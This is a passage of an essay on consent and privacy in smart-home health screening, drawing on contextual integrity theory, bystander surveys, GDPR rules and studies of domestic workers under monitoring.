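A common type of smoke alarm shines a light inside a small chamber and sounds when smoke scatters enough of that light onto a sensor. It detects a hazard rather than a trait of a person, and it works the same way whoever is in the room. The noise warns everyone at once, so no resident learns more than another. A basic model also keeps no record, so nobody can look up past alarms.

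These features do not all matter equally. Suppose the alarm silently texted Ana and logged the time and the room. It would still detect only smoke, but after a few months Ana might learn from the log that the 15-year-old smokes at the bedroom window. Informing everyone is a safeguard only when the danger affects everyone. If a speaker announced to the whole home that Ben probably has sleep apnoea, that would be worse than a private message to Ana, even if the speaker then deleted the result.

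A fall detector resembles a smoke alarm in that it responds to an event, and a person on the floor may need help within minutes. But it has to track people while they are still upright, which a smoke alarm does not do. A designer could reduce this difference by having the unit analyse its signals internally, sound a loud tone in the room, call for help if nobody cancels it, and then delete the data. The main drawback is that a doctor would want the history, because repeated falls are a warning sign. Once the device keeps that history, though, it is monitoring how frail Ana's mother is, and that is something to ask her about.

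Cough detection is less like a smoke alarm. An infectious cough can endanger other people in the room, so it is partly a shared hazard. But a single cough means almost nothing, so the system has to keep a record, counting coughs for hours or days and comparing the total with the usual number. On this view, the device might not need anyone's consent if it only announced that there was more coughing than usual and suggested opening a window. If it identified the cleaner as the one coughing and told Ana, it would have made a health finding about an employee, who could lose a day's pay because of it.

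Dementia screening has none of the three features. It looks for a trait, it compares someone's speech or movement over months, and it gives no reason to alert the whole household. No one will come to immediate harm if Ana's mother is not screened, so there is time to ask her, or whoever may decide for her. Even a supporter of this view should therefore want consent here.

A good purpose also justifies little if the screening doesn't work. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticises developers who infer complex human characteristics from whatever data they have, and compares them to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Its main example is software that infers people's politics from their social media profiles. Most research on speech and memory loss has used set tasks, so a company that looked for dementia in commands to a kitchen speaker would deserve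 the same criticism if it chose the commands mainly because it already stored them.

### Contextual integrity

The smoke alarm example suggests which features matter but does not explain why the same information can be harmless when one person has it and harmful when another does. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, is one attempt to explain this. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or personal control. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, such as health care, education or friendship, and those norms are legitimate.

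Describing a flow takes five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes.

Consent is one possible transmission principle. Others are that the law requires the flow of information, that the recipient keeps it confidential, or that each side can see the other equally well. Nissenbaum contrasts this view with "notice and choice", which accepts any practice as long as people know about it and may refuse. *Position* (2025), a paper about language models, criticizes researchers who cite her theory but look at only one parameter, for example by building tools that only enforce consent.

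If Ben shows his doctor the finding that his breathing stops 30 times an hour, and the doctor keeps it confidential, the information is shared in line with long-standing medical norms. The pad would break those norms by sending the finding to his employer. This would be true even if Ben drove a bus, because his employer needs to know whether he is fit to work, not how he slept on a particular night. Sending the finding to an advertiser would also break the norms, and people would still object even if Ben had once ticked a box allowing it. Sharing it with Ana is harder to judge because, although partners learn a great deal about each other's sleep, until recently none of them received a nightly count, so no settled norm covers it.

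Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, set out a procedure for such cases. The analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow of information and compares it with existing norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm or no norm covers it, the analyst weighs who gains and loses (including any shift in power), values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting.

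Screening in Ana's bedroom might get Ben treatment he needs. It would also give Ana ongoing information about his body that he has refused to give her, and couples depend on trust. If nobody had asked Ben, sending the result to him alone would achieve most of the medical benefit. But he has said no, and the screening would protect hardly anyone except him, so his autonomy should probably prevail. Someone who put health first, though, could follow the same procedure and side with Ana.

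The home is also the nanny's workplace, so more than one set of norms applies to her. *Smart Home Bystanders*, by Bernd, Frik and colleagues, includes preliminary notes on nannies' Reddit posts. In some, nannies considered a video acceptable if only the mother watched it but a possible violation if the father did. Nannies might likewise accept parents using the camera to check for abuse but not to micromanage them.

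That last distinction is about how parents use the video, but use is not one of the theory's five parameters. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding it as a sixth, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Its absence is a considerable gap for anyone who wants to base a view about purpose on the theory, though some researchers treat purpose as part of the transmission principle.

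Nissenbaum also argues that people have no norms about who may receive raw sensor data, because a single pulse from a motion detector appears to mean nothing. But software can combine thousands of pulses into a finding that someone's memory is failing. Norms about the pulses are therefore not enough, and a household would need to settle who may receive the finding.

### What people say they accept

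*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), by Apthorpe and colleagues, reports an early survey in which 1,731 Americans rated how acceptable it was for smart home devices to share their owner's data, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Sharing data in an emergency, with no mention of consent, averaged above zero for every recipient except government intelligence agencies. Sharing with the owner's consent was the only condition that averaged above zero for every recipient, with scores from 0.58 to 1.38. People evidently care about consent to the use of their own data, but the survey did not cover bystanders.

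*Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked 761 participants in the US to imagine being either a device owner or a bystander in one of four situations: domestic work, shared housing, a night at a friend's home or an Airbnb stay. The device was a camera, a speaker or a door lock in a common space. The owner had either said nothing about it, mentioned it without details or explained what it did with data. Participants gave 33,674 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data, as the researchers varied the data's format, recipient and purpose.

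Recipient and purpose affected the ratings most. The study reports changes in odds, and 82% lower odds do not mean that 82% fewer people accept something. The last column below shows what each change means for a participant who had an even chance of giving a favourable rating in the comparison case.

| Change to the scenario | Change in odds of a more favourable rating | Chance of a favourable rating, if 50% before |
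|---|---|---|
| **Recipient, compared with the device owner** | | |
| Manufacturer's employees | 59% lower | 29% |
| Government entity | 59% lower | 29% |
| Another company's employees | 77% lower | 19% |
| Owner's friends, family or neighbours | 82% lower | 15% |
| **Purpose, compared with keeping people in the home safe** | | |
| Investigating a crime | 77% higher | 64% |
| Fixing or improving the device | 50% lower | 33% |
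| Enforcing house rules | 68% lower | 24% |
| Sharing a memory | 75% lower | 20% |
| Personalised recommendations | 79% lower | 17% |
| Monitoring work | 82% lower | 15% |

The format of the data mattered less. The odds were 19% higher for logs of device use than for audio, and did not differ between video and audio. The odds were 43% lower for smart speakers than for cameras.

How much the owner had told the bystander made no significant difference on its own, which is good evidence that notice alone does little to make a data flow acceptable. It is much weaker evidence about consent, because the survey never varied whether the bystander had agreed. Frik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and colleagues that did look at consent, in which participants set the strictest requirements for devices belonging to people they lived with. One explanation Frik and colleagues suggest is that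 consent matters more when a device collects data than when someone later shares it. If so, a household would still need to ask before switching a sensor on.

Overall, the ratings of participants playing owners and bystanders did not differ significantly, but some of their other answers did. Participants playing the owner, who chooses the settings in a real home, were more likely than those playing the bystander to think it acceptable for the owner to share the bystander's data (44% against 25%). They were also twice as likely to say that bystanders needed no privacy controls (12% against 6%), and more willing to keep a bystander's data until the bystander asked them to delete it (49% against 39%). They tended to accept an owner receiving the data to monitor work, while those playing the bystander did not.

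When the researchers asked what controls bystanders should have, 21% of participants suggested telling them about the device and its data practices, 17% suggested some way to opt out, and only 6% suggested getting their consent or permission.

The survey did not cover health findings or relationships within a family, so it doesn't show what people would think of Ben's apnoea score. Its results also raise a difficulty for this view, because respondents rated safety among the most acceptable purposes and monitoring work the least acceptable, yet Ana could describe the same camera on the nanny as serving either purpose.

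### Legal grounds other than consent

Europe's GDPR already lets a company use personal data without consent if it has one of five other legal grounds. Ana needs no legal ground while she stays within the household exemption, so this requirement applies mainly to the vendor.

Another ground, vital interests, covers processing necessary to protect someone's life. It suits a call for help when Ana's mother is lying injured on the kitchen floor, but is a poor fit for the months of monitoring beforehand, when nobody's life is in immediate danger.

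Legitimate interests is a more flexible ground. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on it on 10 November 2026, and Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026) summarises the three conditions a company must meet before it starts. The company's interest must be lawful and real, not speculative. It must strictly need the data, so it cannot use this ground if a less intrusive method would work just as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

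The vendor of a kitchen fall sensor could make a decent case for using ordinary movement data on this ground. Ben might answer that an alarm button is less intrusive, but a button is less effective for someone who forgets to press it. A vendor that used a camera where radar would work equally well should fail the second step.

Fewer of these options are available for health data. A company that processes it needs both a legal ground and one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* reports that the EDPB repeated this requirement in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, and stressed that there is no general exemption for sensitive data collected incidentally. Legitimate interests is not an Article 9 exception, and vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting.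 Ben is capable and has refused, so a vendor could not use either for his apnoea score. Another exception covers care by health professionals bound by secrecy, but it does not cover a retail pad that Ana bought for his side of the bed.

The wording of an alert may also affect which rule applies. "Someone is on the kitchen floor" might count as ordinary personal data, but "Ana's mother has fallen and hurt her hip" is almost certainly health data, since the CJEU treated a foot injury that way in *Lindqvist*. A vendor that wants to avoid the stricter rule for health data therefore has a reason to make its alerts less specific.

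The UK has gone further in approving purposes in advance. *Recognised legitimate interest*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists purposes that include safeguarding and emergencies. An organisation relying on one of these must show that its use of the data is necessary, but it does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's rights. But the ICO's *Safeguarding condition* says that anyone using health information must also comply with Article 9 of the UK GDPR.

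### Who decides which purposes are good enough

Ben could fairly ask who decides whether a need is serious and the safeguards are adequate. If the vendor decides, it has a financial incentive to call many needs serious. If the test is what most people accept, Ben's objection is only one opinion among many. If his consent is required, he can refuse without persuading anyone that his reasons are good.

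Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, because it assumes they reflect a settled compromise between different interests. A critic can object that norms often survive because they suit powerful people. Nissenbaum acknowledges a version of this problem and hopes that the later steps of the evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention", but whether they do depends heavily on who carries them out.

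Defenders of the view reply that consent protects only people who can refuse. A study from Jordan supports them. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) examined monitoring in homes before and after the country passed a data protection law in 2023. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and carried out 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. The interviewees were domestic workers, members of households that employed them, regulators, labour law experts and activists.

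Many domestic workers in Jordan are migrants under a sponsorship system called kafala, and they cannot resign or leave the country without their employer's written approval. One worker said of a camera, "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there." In 2022, some workers questioned the monitoring or tried to negotiate. By 2025, the interviewers heard less of this and more about workers adapting to it. An activist said that this apparent acceptance was often "survival".

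The new law made people more aware of privacy but did not make clear how it applied inside homes, and some employers took that as permission. The researchers call this the compliance paradox. They recommend moving beyond consent-centred designs to measures such as mechanical lens covers, limits on profiling, and ways for the people being monitored to object.

The evidence for a change over time is weak, since only four of the seven workers interviewed in 2025 had taken part in 2022. Kafala also puts workers under far more pressure than Ana's nanny probably faces, and the study was about monitoring work, not health screening. Still, the study clearly shows that workers can go along with a camera without really agreeing to it.

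The view that purpose matters most is weaker if it takes stated purposes at face value, since anyone can claim a good one. In 2022, employers mostly justified their cameras as a way to keep the home safe, which is the kind of purpose survey participants accept. The limits therefore have to bind the account holder as well as the vendor.

In many countries, labour law does not let a worker sign away the minimum wage or the safety guard on a machine, because employers could otherwise make doing so a condition of the job. A ban on cameras in bathrooms would protect a nanny in the same way, whatever she had signed.

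But this reply supports only the half of the view that forbids some screening even when people consent, which gives them more protection. Allowing screening over someone's refusal reduces their protection, and the pressure on the nanny to say yes is no reason to ignore Ben when he says no. The case for overriding him has to rest on the comparison with the smoke alarm, where someone else is in serious danger, no less intrusive device would protect them, and the person who objects loses very little.

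A kitchen fall detector that sounds an alarm, keeps no history and reports nothing else comes close to meeting those conditions. Ben's objection to it should probably give way to the risk that Ana's mother will lie on the floor for hours. The apnoea pad does not come close to meeting the conditions, because it would mainly protect Ben himself. Even with the fall detector, he would need a guarantee that a software update will not start analysing how he walks, since on this view he could not veto it.

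## Whether guests agree by entering the home

Ben cannot avoid the sensors without leaving his own home, but the friend staying this weekend has another home to go to. If Ana explains the screening in advance and her friend comes anyway, it is natural to think the friend has agreed to it. People treat other features of a home this way. For example, a guest who accepts an invitation knowing that the hosts have a large dog has little reason to complain about it.

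The argument that people agree to screening by entering the home works better for guests than for residents such as the woman in *Garner v. Amazon*, who lost part of her claim because she went on living with a speaker after learning what it recorded. But it holds for guests only under three conditions. They must hear about the screening before setting out, because someone standing at the door with a suitcase has much less choice. They must also understand what the system infers as well as what it records. Everyone knows what to expect from a dog, but few people would guess that a pad under a mattress can produce an apnoea score. Finally, guests must be able to refuse without much hardship, because otherwise coming in shows only that refusing would have been worse.

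### Three visitors

Suppose Ana has put a second pad in the spare bed. On Tuesday she messages her friend that the pad measures breathing, can flag sleep apnoea and sends the result to Ana's phone. The friend can ask Ana to remove the pad, book a hotel or suggest meeting for lunch instead. These options may be awkward or cost some money, but they give the friend a real choice. If Ana first mentions the pad at bedtime on Friday, the friend has almost no choice left.

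Even after the Tuesday message, the friend's arrival is weak evidence of agreement. The friend may have put up with the pad to see Ana. Ana would learn far more by offering to unplug it. If the friend tells her to leave it on, she no longer needs to infer agreement from the visit.

A neighbour who drops in to return a ladder gets no notice beforehand. She could read on a sign by the door that the hall has sensors, though probably not what can be inferred from their data. She can easily refuse by handing over the ladder on the doorstep. A ten-minute visit also reveals little about her health, so her poor understanding matters less. It would matter more if she came every day, because software could then track changes in her walk over months.

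Suppose that Ana's brother has lost his flat and has nowhere else to stay. Even if Ana explains everything weeks ahead and he understands it perfectly, he would otherwise be sleeping in his car, so his moving in is no better evidence of agreement than Ben's staying. A signed form would only make his agreement look freer than it was. Ana would have to ask for his consent separately and convince him that he can stay even if he refuses. If he stays for months, he is also effectively a co-occupant, and the arguments about Ben apply to him.

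### Whether hosts tell and guests ask

Many hosts would not tell guests about their smart home devices. *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 200 owners of such devices and 100 people who owned none, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Only 42% of the owners would tell visitors that the devices were there, and 21% would tell them what types of data the devices collect. About a quarter did not want to make visitors uncomfortable. A third said they didn't understand their devices well enough to explain them, which is a serious problem for a theory that relies on the host to inform the guest.

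Of the people without devices, 72% felt uncomfortable or vulnerable about other people's devices collecting their data, but 62% did not expect owners to tell them about it. Some owners assumed visitors didn't care because they asked no questions, while some visitors thought it would be odd to raise the subject in someone else's home, so both had a reason to say nothing. When Alshehri and colleagues asked what visitors would do if an owner did not address their concerns, 40% said they would not go in. The rest would go in or do something else, so a worried guest's entry doesn't reliably show that they are no longer worried.

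That sample probably overstates how much the average guest minds, because it left out guests who own such devices themselves. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) found in *I would have to evaluate their objections* that owners were more positive about devices in every setting. They ran five focus groups with 21 people, then surveyed 386 American adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 91% had encountered someone else's smart device. When participants rated four kinds of device in five settings, they disliked the device's presence only 20% of the time. But the devices were ordinary cameras, speakers, lights and appliances, and nobody asked participants about health findings.

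The survey also asked participants whether they would turn off or move a device that was making someone uncomfortable.

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working in their home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Neighbours | 29% | 16% | 55% |

So Ana's friend would probably succeed by asking. Alshehri and colleagues similarly found that 70% of owners were willing to address a relative's concerns. These questions were hypothetical, and people may be less accommodating when they rely on the device to protect a parent.

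There is much less evidence that guests do ask. In Cobb and colleagues' survey, only six participants described talking to an owner about a device. Six out of 386 is not a rate, because the text box was optional and others may have asked without mentioning it. But in response to the same kind of question, 33 people said they had unplugged, muted or covered a device in their own home, and only six said they had done so at a friend's or relative's. One participant said that it was not for a visitor to decide what friends or family used, so they put up with the devices.

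Owners who answered "it depends" most often wanted to judge the reason for the objection. One would refuse a cousin they considered paranoid but might agree if the reason were cultural. These guests don't really have a right to refuse, because the host decides whether their reason is good enough. Giving a reason can also defeat the purpose of objecting. If Ana's friend has sleep apnoea and wants to keep it private, explaining why they object to the pad would reveal it.

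### Pressure counts for more than ignorance

Most remedies for guests focus on informing them. Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *More than just informed*, tested whether information is what people care about most. Each of 360 American adults read three of six short stories in which a device collected data about someone who didn't control it, and rated how acceptable this was on a seven-point scale. The researchers then added one fact that undermined consent, for example that the person had not been told or could not delete the data, and asked for a new rating.

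The average fell from 4.44 to 3.67. It fell most, by 1.4 points, when participants learned that the person had felt pressured into being near the device. This was a larger drop than when they learned that nobody had informed the person. But when asked directly, participants agreed most strongly with statements about the importance of being informed. People may think of information first when they consider consent in general, and notice pressure once they see a case of it.

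In Frik and colleagues' survey of 761 people, by contrast, how much the owner had disclosed made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues asked people to rate a story again right after adding one fact, which draws attention to that fact and may exaggerate its importance. But this should affect all six facts about equally, so their ranking, with pressure first, is more trustworthy than the size of the drop. That ranking counts against treating Ana's brother as having agreed, however well she has informed him.

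Nearly half the participants (48%) said they had not been informed about how someone else's device collected data, while 9% had felt pressured to be near one. Participants judged the pressure to be more serious than the lack of information.

Of the 360 participants, 78% considered the owner very responsible for obtaining consent, and 81% thought the person whose data the device collects had no responsibility for it. Ana could not easily convince them that her friend should have asked. Participants disagreed widely about how responsible manufacturers were.

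The study provides limited evidence about a friend's visit because both of its stories about hosts and guests took place in short-term rentals between strangers. None of the six added facts was about inference, such as the device being able to work out a medical condition from what it sensed. The surveys by Cobb and colleagues and Alshehri and colleagues were also about data collection, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether guests understand what a screening system could infer about them.

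*The Skewed Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Environments* (Windl and Mayer, 2022) reports a study in which 170 people watched videos of ten devices and rated how much each worried them. They worried significantly more about home devices such as smart speakers than about phones and laptops that can do the same things, and they worried more when they had a weaker tie to the owner. If people judge a device by the kind of object it is, guests may be wary of the speaker in Ana's kitchen and never think about the bed.

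### Signs, messages, guest modes and switches

*Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on people affected by devices they don't control, 51 of which recommended technical remedies. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from interviews, workshops, mock-ups and prototypes. Only three of the papers that took a design approach included field studies. The review also excluded work that focused only on people whose health a system monitors at home, so it offers only indirect lessons about guests and health screening.

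A sign is the simplest remedy, and participants in Cobb and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly suggested one. It needs no conversation and could inform the neighbour. Windl and Mayer recommend informing people in the entrance area, which is early enough for the neighbour but too late for a friend who has travelled for three hours. Saqib and colleagues note that visitors may overlook or misunderstand labels and that owners may not want to display them. A sign that reads "Recording in progress" would also mislead people about a radar unit that records no pictures or sound but can detect a limp.

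A message from the host works better for anyone Ana has invited. Of the people without devices whom Alshehri and colleagues surveyed, 80% wanted to hear about data practices from the owner personally, and three-quarters of those preferred an email, text or app notification. A message avoids an awkward talk in the hall and gives the guest time to think, but the host has to send it. The vendor could help by writing a short, accurate text for Ana to forward that explains what the device can infer, since many owners can't explain that themselves.

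Devices can also signal their presence with lights, beeps or speech. Lights are now common on cameras and speakers, but Saqib and colleagues report that people confuse "off" with "standby" and find obtrusive signals annoying or unsettling. Some people fear that an owner has taped over the light.

A guest mode changes what the device does, so it could protect even a guest who never reads the notice. When Saqib and colleagues checked vendors' web pages, anyone could turn on guest mode on Google's speakers by voice, and the speaker would then stop saving conversations to the owner's account. This is a good design because the guest doesn't need the owner's password or permission. But this mode limits what the speaker saves, and Ana's friend needs one that stops the system from making health findings. The guest also has to know that the mode exists, and the review doesn't report how many people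 use it.

An automatic guest mode would have to detect guests. It could do this by recognising faces or voices, but the system would then be examining strangers in order to protect them, and the lawsuits over familiar-face features raise the same problem. Counting people is less intrusive, and a radar unit that follows up to ten people could do it, but it would often fail in Ana's home. Five people live there, so a sixth must be a visitor, but if Ana and Ben go out and the friend stays in, the count is four, which looks normal. Ana could instead enter the visit in the app, but she might forget.

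Physical controls are the easiest to trust. A guest can see a shutter over a lens, and a switch that disconnects a microphone doesn't depend on software. Some shutters are less reassuring because the owner may be able to reopen them from a phone. Radar and Wi-Fi sensors have no lens to cover, so the clearest sign that they're off is that they're visibly unplugged. A switch within reach doesn't help much if guests feel they shouldn't touch their host's things. Ana could solve this by turning the device off herself before her friend arrives.

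In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, when choosing how to limit data collection, device owners most often chose to turn off all the devices, while people without devices most often chose to turn them off in some rooms. One person without devices was happy for owners to use theirs at home but wanted them off in the guest bedroom and bathroom. Ana may therefore be willing to turn off more than her friend wants, and unplugging the pad in the spare room might be enough.

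### Short-term rentals

The argument that guests agree by entering the home seems to fit paying guests better than friends. Paying guests read a listing before booking, can choose another property and don't risk a friendship by refusing. Yet participants in Cobb and colleagues' survey were uneasy about devices in rentals 33% of the time, compared with 17% for devices in their own homes.

Cybernews' *Landlords put AI behind Ring cameras to monitor guests* describes third-party AI apps that hosts use to analyse footage from outdoor Ring cameras. One, GuardCat, costs $7.99 per camera a month and alerts the host if more people arrive than were booked. Another, ZoneGauge, costs $5 a month and estimates how many people came, without storing images or recognising faces. Some hosts add indoor equipment that measures noise, detects crowds from Wi-Fi signals or senses cigarette smoke. This is household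 screening for wrongdoing, usually parties. The article relies largely on hosts' Reddit posts and vendors' advertising, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

Hosts there advise one another to disclose the equipment in the listing. That gives guests notice in time, but a guest who reads "camera at the front door" won't learn that an app counts the people who pass it. Cybernews adds that the apps have their own privacy policies and one app keeps videos for 396 days.

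Airbnb used to require hosts to disclose indoor cameras, as Alshehri and colleagues described in 2022. Since 30 April 2024, it has banned indoor security cameras in its listings worldwide, even in shared living rooms and even if the host discloses them. It still allows outdoor cameras and noise monitors that measure loudness without recording, as long as hosts disclose them. Vrbo, a rival platform, had already banned indoor surveillance.

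The change supports the view that purpose and safeguards matter more than consent. Airbnb had standard listings, advance notice and plenty of alternatives, which made it about as good a setting as any for consent by booking, and it still banned some devices outright. But a rule about cameras doesn't clearly cover a radar unit on the ceiling or a pad in the bed, and a host could learn a good deal about a guest's health from either.

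### Pausing the screening for visitors

Some of the people whom health monitoring would protect want to pause it for visitors. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025) reports on 112 people aged 50 and over from the New York region, all living independently, who completed a survey and joined one of 11 discussion sessions between 2018 and 2022. In the discussions, they insisted on being able to switch monitoring off, for their own privacy and to protect visitors such as grandchildren and house guests. They also did not want their families to know when they were entertaining.

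The researchers give no percentage for this, and most participants were college graduates discussing sensors they didn't yet have at home. But the survey answers suggest that people want monitoring most when nobody else is there to help, so pausing it would matter least when they have company. The odds of being comfortable with as many sensors as needed were 46% higher for times when participants were home alone than in general, and more than twice as high for times when they were ill.

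*Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* (Mujirishvili, Maidhof and colleagues, 2023), a review of 22 studies of camera systems for older or disabled people, found similar worries. Some participants felt uneasy about having visitors and explaining the cameras to them. In one trial, two of six older women were uncomfortable receiving guests during a week of night-time recording. The worry may sometimes be exaggerated, since people who wore cameras in two other studies expected bad reactions but got few. Mujirishvili and colleagues rate the quality of this research as very low. Still, a system that makes Ana's mother reluctant to invite her friends could harm her while it protects her from falls.

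The case for pausing screening by default is that it doesn't depend on a guest speaking up. Guests rarely seem to object, so screening that stays on until someone does will mostly continue. Pausing it until the guest agrees means that Ana has to start the conversation, and most people hold her responsible for it.

The effect of pausing screening on residents depends on the kind of screening and the length of the visit. If Ana pauses apnoea detection for a weekend, she loses only two nights of data, which hardly matters. The same is true of software that looks for slow changes in speech or walking.

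Pausing a fall detector is different because someone could fall while it is off. Suppose Ana's mother falls once a year and is equally likely to fall on any day. The chance that she falls during a two-day pause is about 1 in 180. With ten such weekends a year, it rises to about 1 in 18, and if the brother stayed for three months, it would be about 1 in 4. A guest may hear her fall and help, but guests also sleep and go out. An alarm button could also partly replace the detector.

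If the system pauses whenever an unfamiliar person is present, it could also fail when that person is the danger. Someone who talks their way in to rob Ana's mother would switch off the system that might have called for help.

When an unknown person is present, the system should by default pause health findings that depend on a record, such as apnoea scores, cough counts and changes in walking, and it should sense nothing in the room where a guest sleeps. A fall alarm that keeps no history can stay on in the kitchen and hallway without a guest's agreement, though Ana should still mention it. The paused functions should restart automatically when the visit ends, so that nobody has to remember to turn them back on. Ana's brother may stay for months, so she will have to ask for his agreement.

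## Whether nannies, carers and cleaners can freely refuse

A neighbour who dislikes the sensors in Ana's hall can stay on the doorstep, but the nanny and the cleaner have to come in to do their jobs. If Ana gives each of them a form describing the equipment and both sign, their signatures show that they know about it. Whether they agreed freely depends on what would have happened if they had refused.

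They might well have lost the work if they had refused. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, interviewed 16 American parents who employed nannies or au pairs. Most said they would not be inclined to hire someone who objected to being on camera, often because they would doubt her reliability or wonder what she was trying to get away with. Ana doesn't have to threaten anyone to create this pressure, because the nanny knows who pays her and can't be sure how Ana would react to a refusal.

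Live-in workers risk more by refusing. Suppose Ana's mother gets worse and Ana hires a live-in carer from abroad. If the carer refuses the sensors, she could lose her wages and her bedroom on the same day, and perhaps her right to stay in the country. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, ten of them migrants. Several felt unable to turn down homes with intrusive monitoring because they feared losing the job, endangering their visa or being blacklisted for future placements. The researchers call such consent "largely nominal".

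Some workers do have a choice. One American nanny said that a family paying $25 an hour could film her all they wanted, but she would be less likely to go back to one that paid $15 and lied about the cameras. If she has other offers and takes the better-paid job, she has agreed to the cameras about as freely as people agree to anything at work. But she can avoid cameras only if enough homes don't have them. Another nanny in the study had worked only in homes with nursery cameras for at least eight years. The FilAm's *Immigrant domestic workers are being recorded on the job (Part 1)* reports that about 75% of American parents use nanny cams. That seems high, since many parents have no nanny, but the figure may include ordinary baby monitors.

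### Targets and bystanders

Ana wants to know whether the nanny is rough with the toddler, and a system that checks for this would target the nanny. A microphone meant to count the family's coughs would count hers too, though she would be only a bystander. A radar unit meant for Ana's mother might detect that the nanny moves more slowly when she is tired. A system that tracked heart rate and walking for months might even detect signs of pregnancy before the nanny had told anyone, though this is more speculative.

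Ana has a better claim to findings about how the nanny handles the toddler than to findings about the nanny's pregnancy. Handling the toddler is part of the job, and the nanny can control how she does it. Her pregnancy is not part of the job, and it is none of Ana's business until the nanny chooses to mention it.

Accidental findings can do just as much harm. He, Zhan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 workers and five agency employees in China for *Exploring the Privacy and Security Challenges Faced by Migrant Domestic Workers*. One worker, who looks after mothers and newborns, said that clients and agencies often reject people with hepatitis B, although national law forbids it. Someone could lose work over a cough log in the same way, and she might never learn why Ana stopped calling.

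The same device can also make a worker both a bystander and a target. Some British workers worked in homes with cameras that detect a baby's crying. The camera's log also shows how long the nanny took to respond, and workers feared that employers would use it to judge them. Many of the American parents distinguished sharply between checking on their child and checking on the nanny, but the nannies mostly didn't, because a camera pointed at a toddler also records whoever is holding the toddler.

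### What workers accepted and what employers told them

*Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2022) had already reported what the American nannies thought of cameras. The later paper added the interviews with parents and the nannies' views on other devices.

| Study | Participants | Interviews | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernd and colleagues | 25 US nannies, au pairs and babysitters, all women, two living in | 2019 | English only; no question about immigration status |
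| Abu-Salma and colleagues | The same 25, plus 16 parents | 2019 | The parents did not employ these nannies |
| He and colleagues, China | 26 workers, 17 living in, and 5 agency staff | 2023–24 | No employers; half the workers were men, in a mostly female occupation |
| He and colleagues, UK | 18 workers, 7 living in | Published 2026 | English only; no employers or agencies |

Most of the American nannies were comfortable with smart speakers and smart TVs because those devices had nothing to do with them. Of the 25, 22 had worked with indoor cameras. They generally expected a camera in the child's room and didn't mind one at the front door, but they disagreed about cameras in kitchens and living rooms. All of them ruled out cameras in bathrooms and a nanny's own bedroom.

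Some workers in the other two countries had experienced this. A live-in babysitter in China said that a camera was aimed at her bed and that men in the family could watch the recordings. An agency employee there said that some employers give workers live GPS trackers, which make the workers feel imprisoned. In Britain, a live-in nanny had cameras in her bedroom in a previous job, and a carer had once worked in a home where a camera covered even the bathroom.

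The nannies' acceptance of smart speakers in 2019 is weak evidence that workers would accept a speaker that screens people. One nanny said parents needn't mention an Alexa unless it could record conversations and the parents listened to the recordings. If an update made the speaker report who sounded ill or short-tempered, it would become a device for watching her, even though it looked the same.

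Newer speakers had already worried some of the British workers. One found a previous worker's data still stored in the household's system and asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" The system in Ana's home may likewise keep her nanny's data long after the nanny leaves the job.

Most of the American parents thought they should tell a nanny about indoor cameras, but fewer had done so. Only one had deliberately kept a camera secret. Others assumed that the nanny could see the camera or wouldn't care. One family didn't tell their nanny when they put in a second camera, because the nanny hadn't complained about the first.

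The parents often assumed that a nanny who asked nothing didn't mind, but several nannies hadn't asked because they feared looking as if they had something to hide. Most of the parents said they wouldn't have found the question suspicious. A two-minute conversation would have cleared this up, but the nannies had to start it, and they had less power than the parents.

Contracts rarely help. British workers complained of vague terms such as "CCTV" and "security systems", which can include cameras that detect crying. One nanny's contract promised her shampoo and toothpaste but didn't mention the cameras. In *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025), some product team members said the devices' privacy settings protect owners but often don't account for domestic workers, who lack the power to consent.

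Most of the American nannies thought it inappropriate for parents to have to seek their permission for a camera, which would have given them a veto like the one Ben might claim. Some who rejected the word "permission" still wanted parents to ask for their consent. Consent here seems to mean that the nanny can decide whether to work there once she knows about the camera, whereas permission would let her decide what Ana installs.

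### How workers responded

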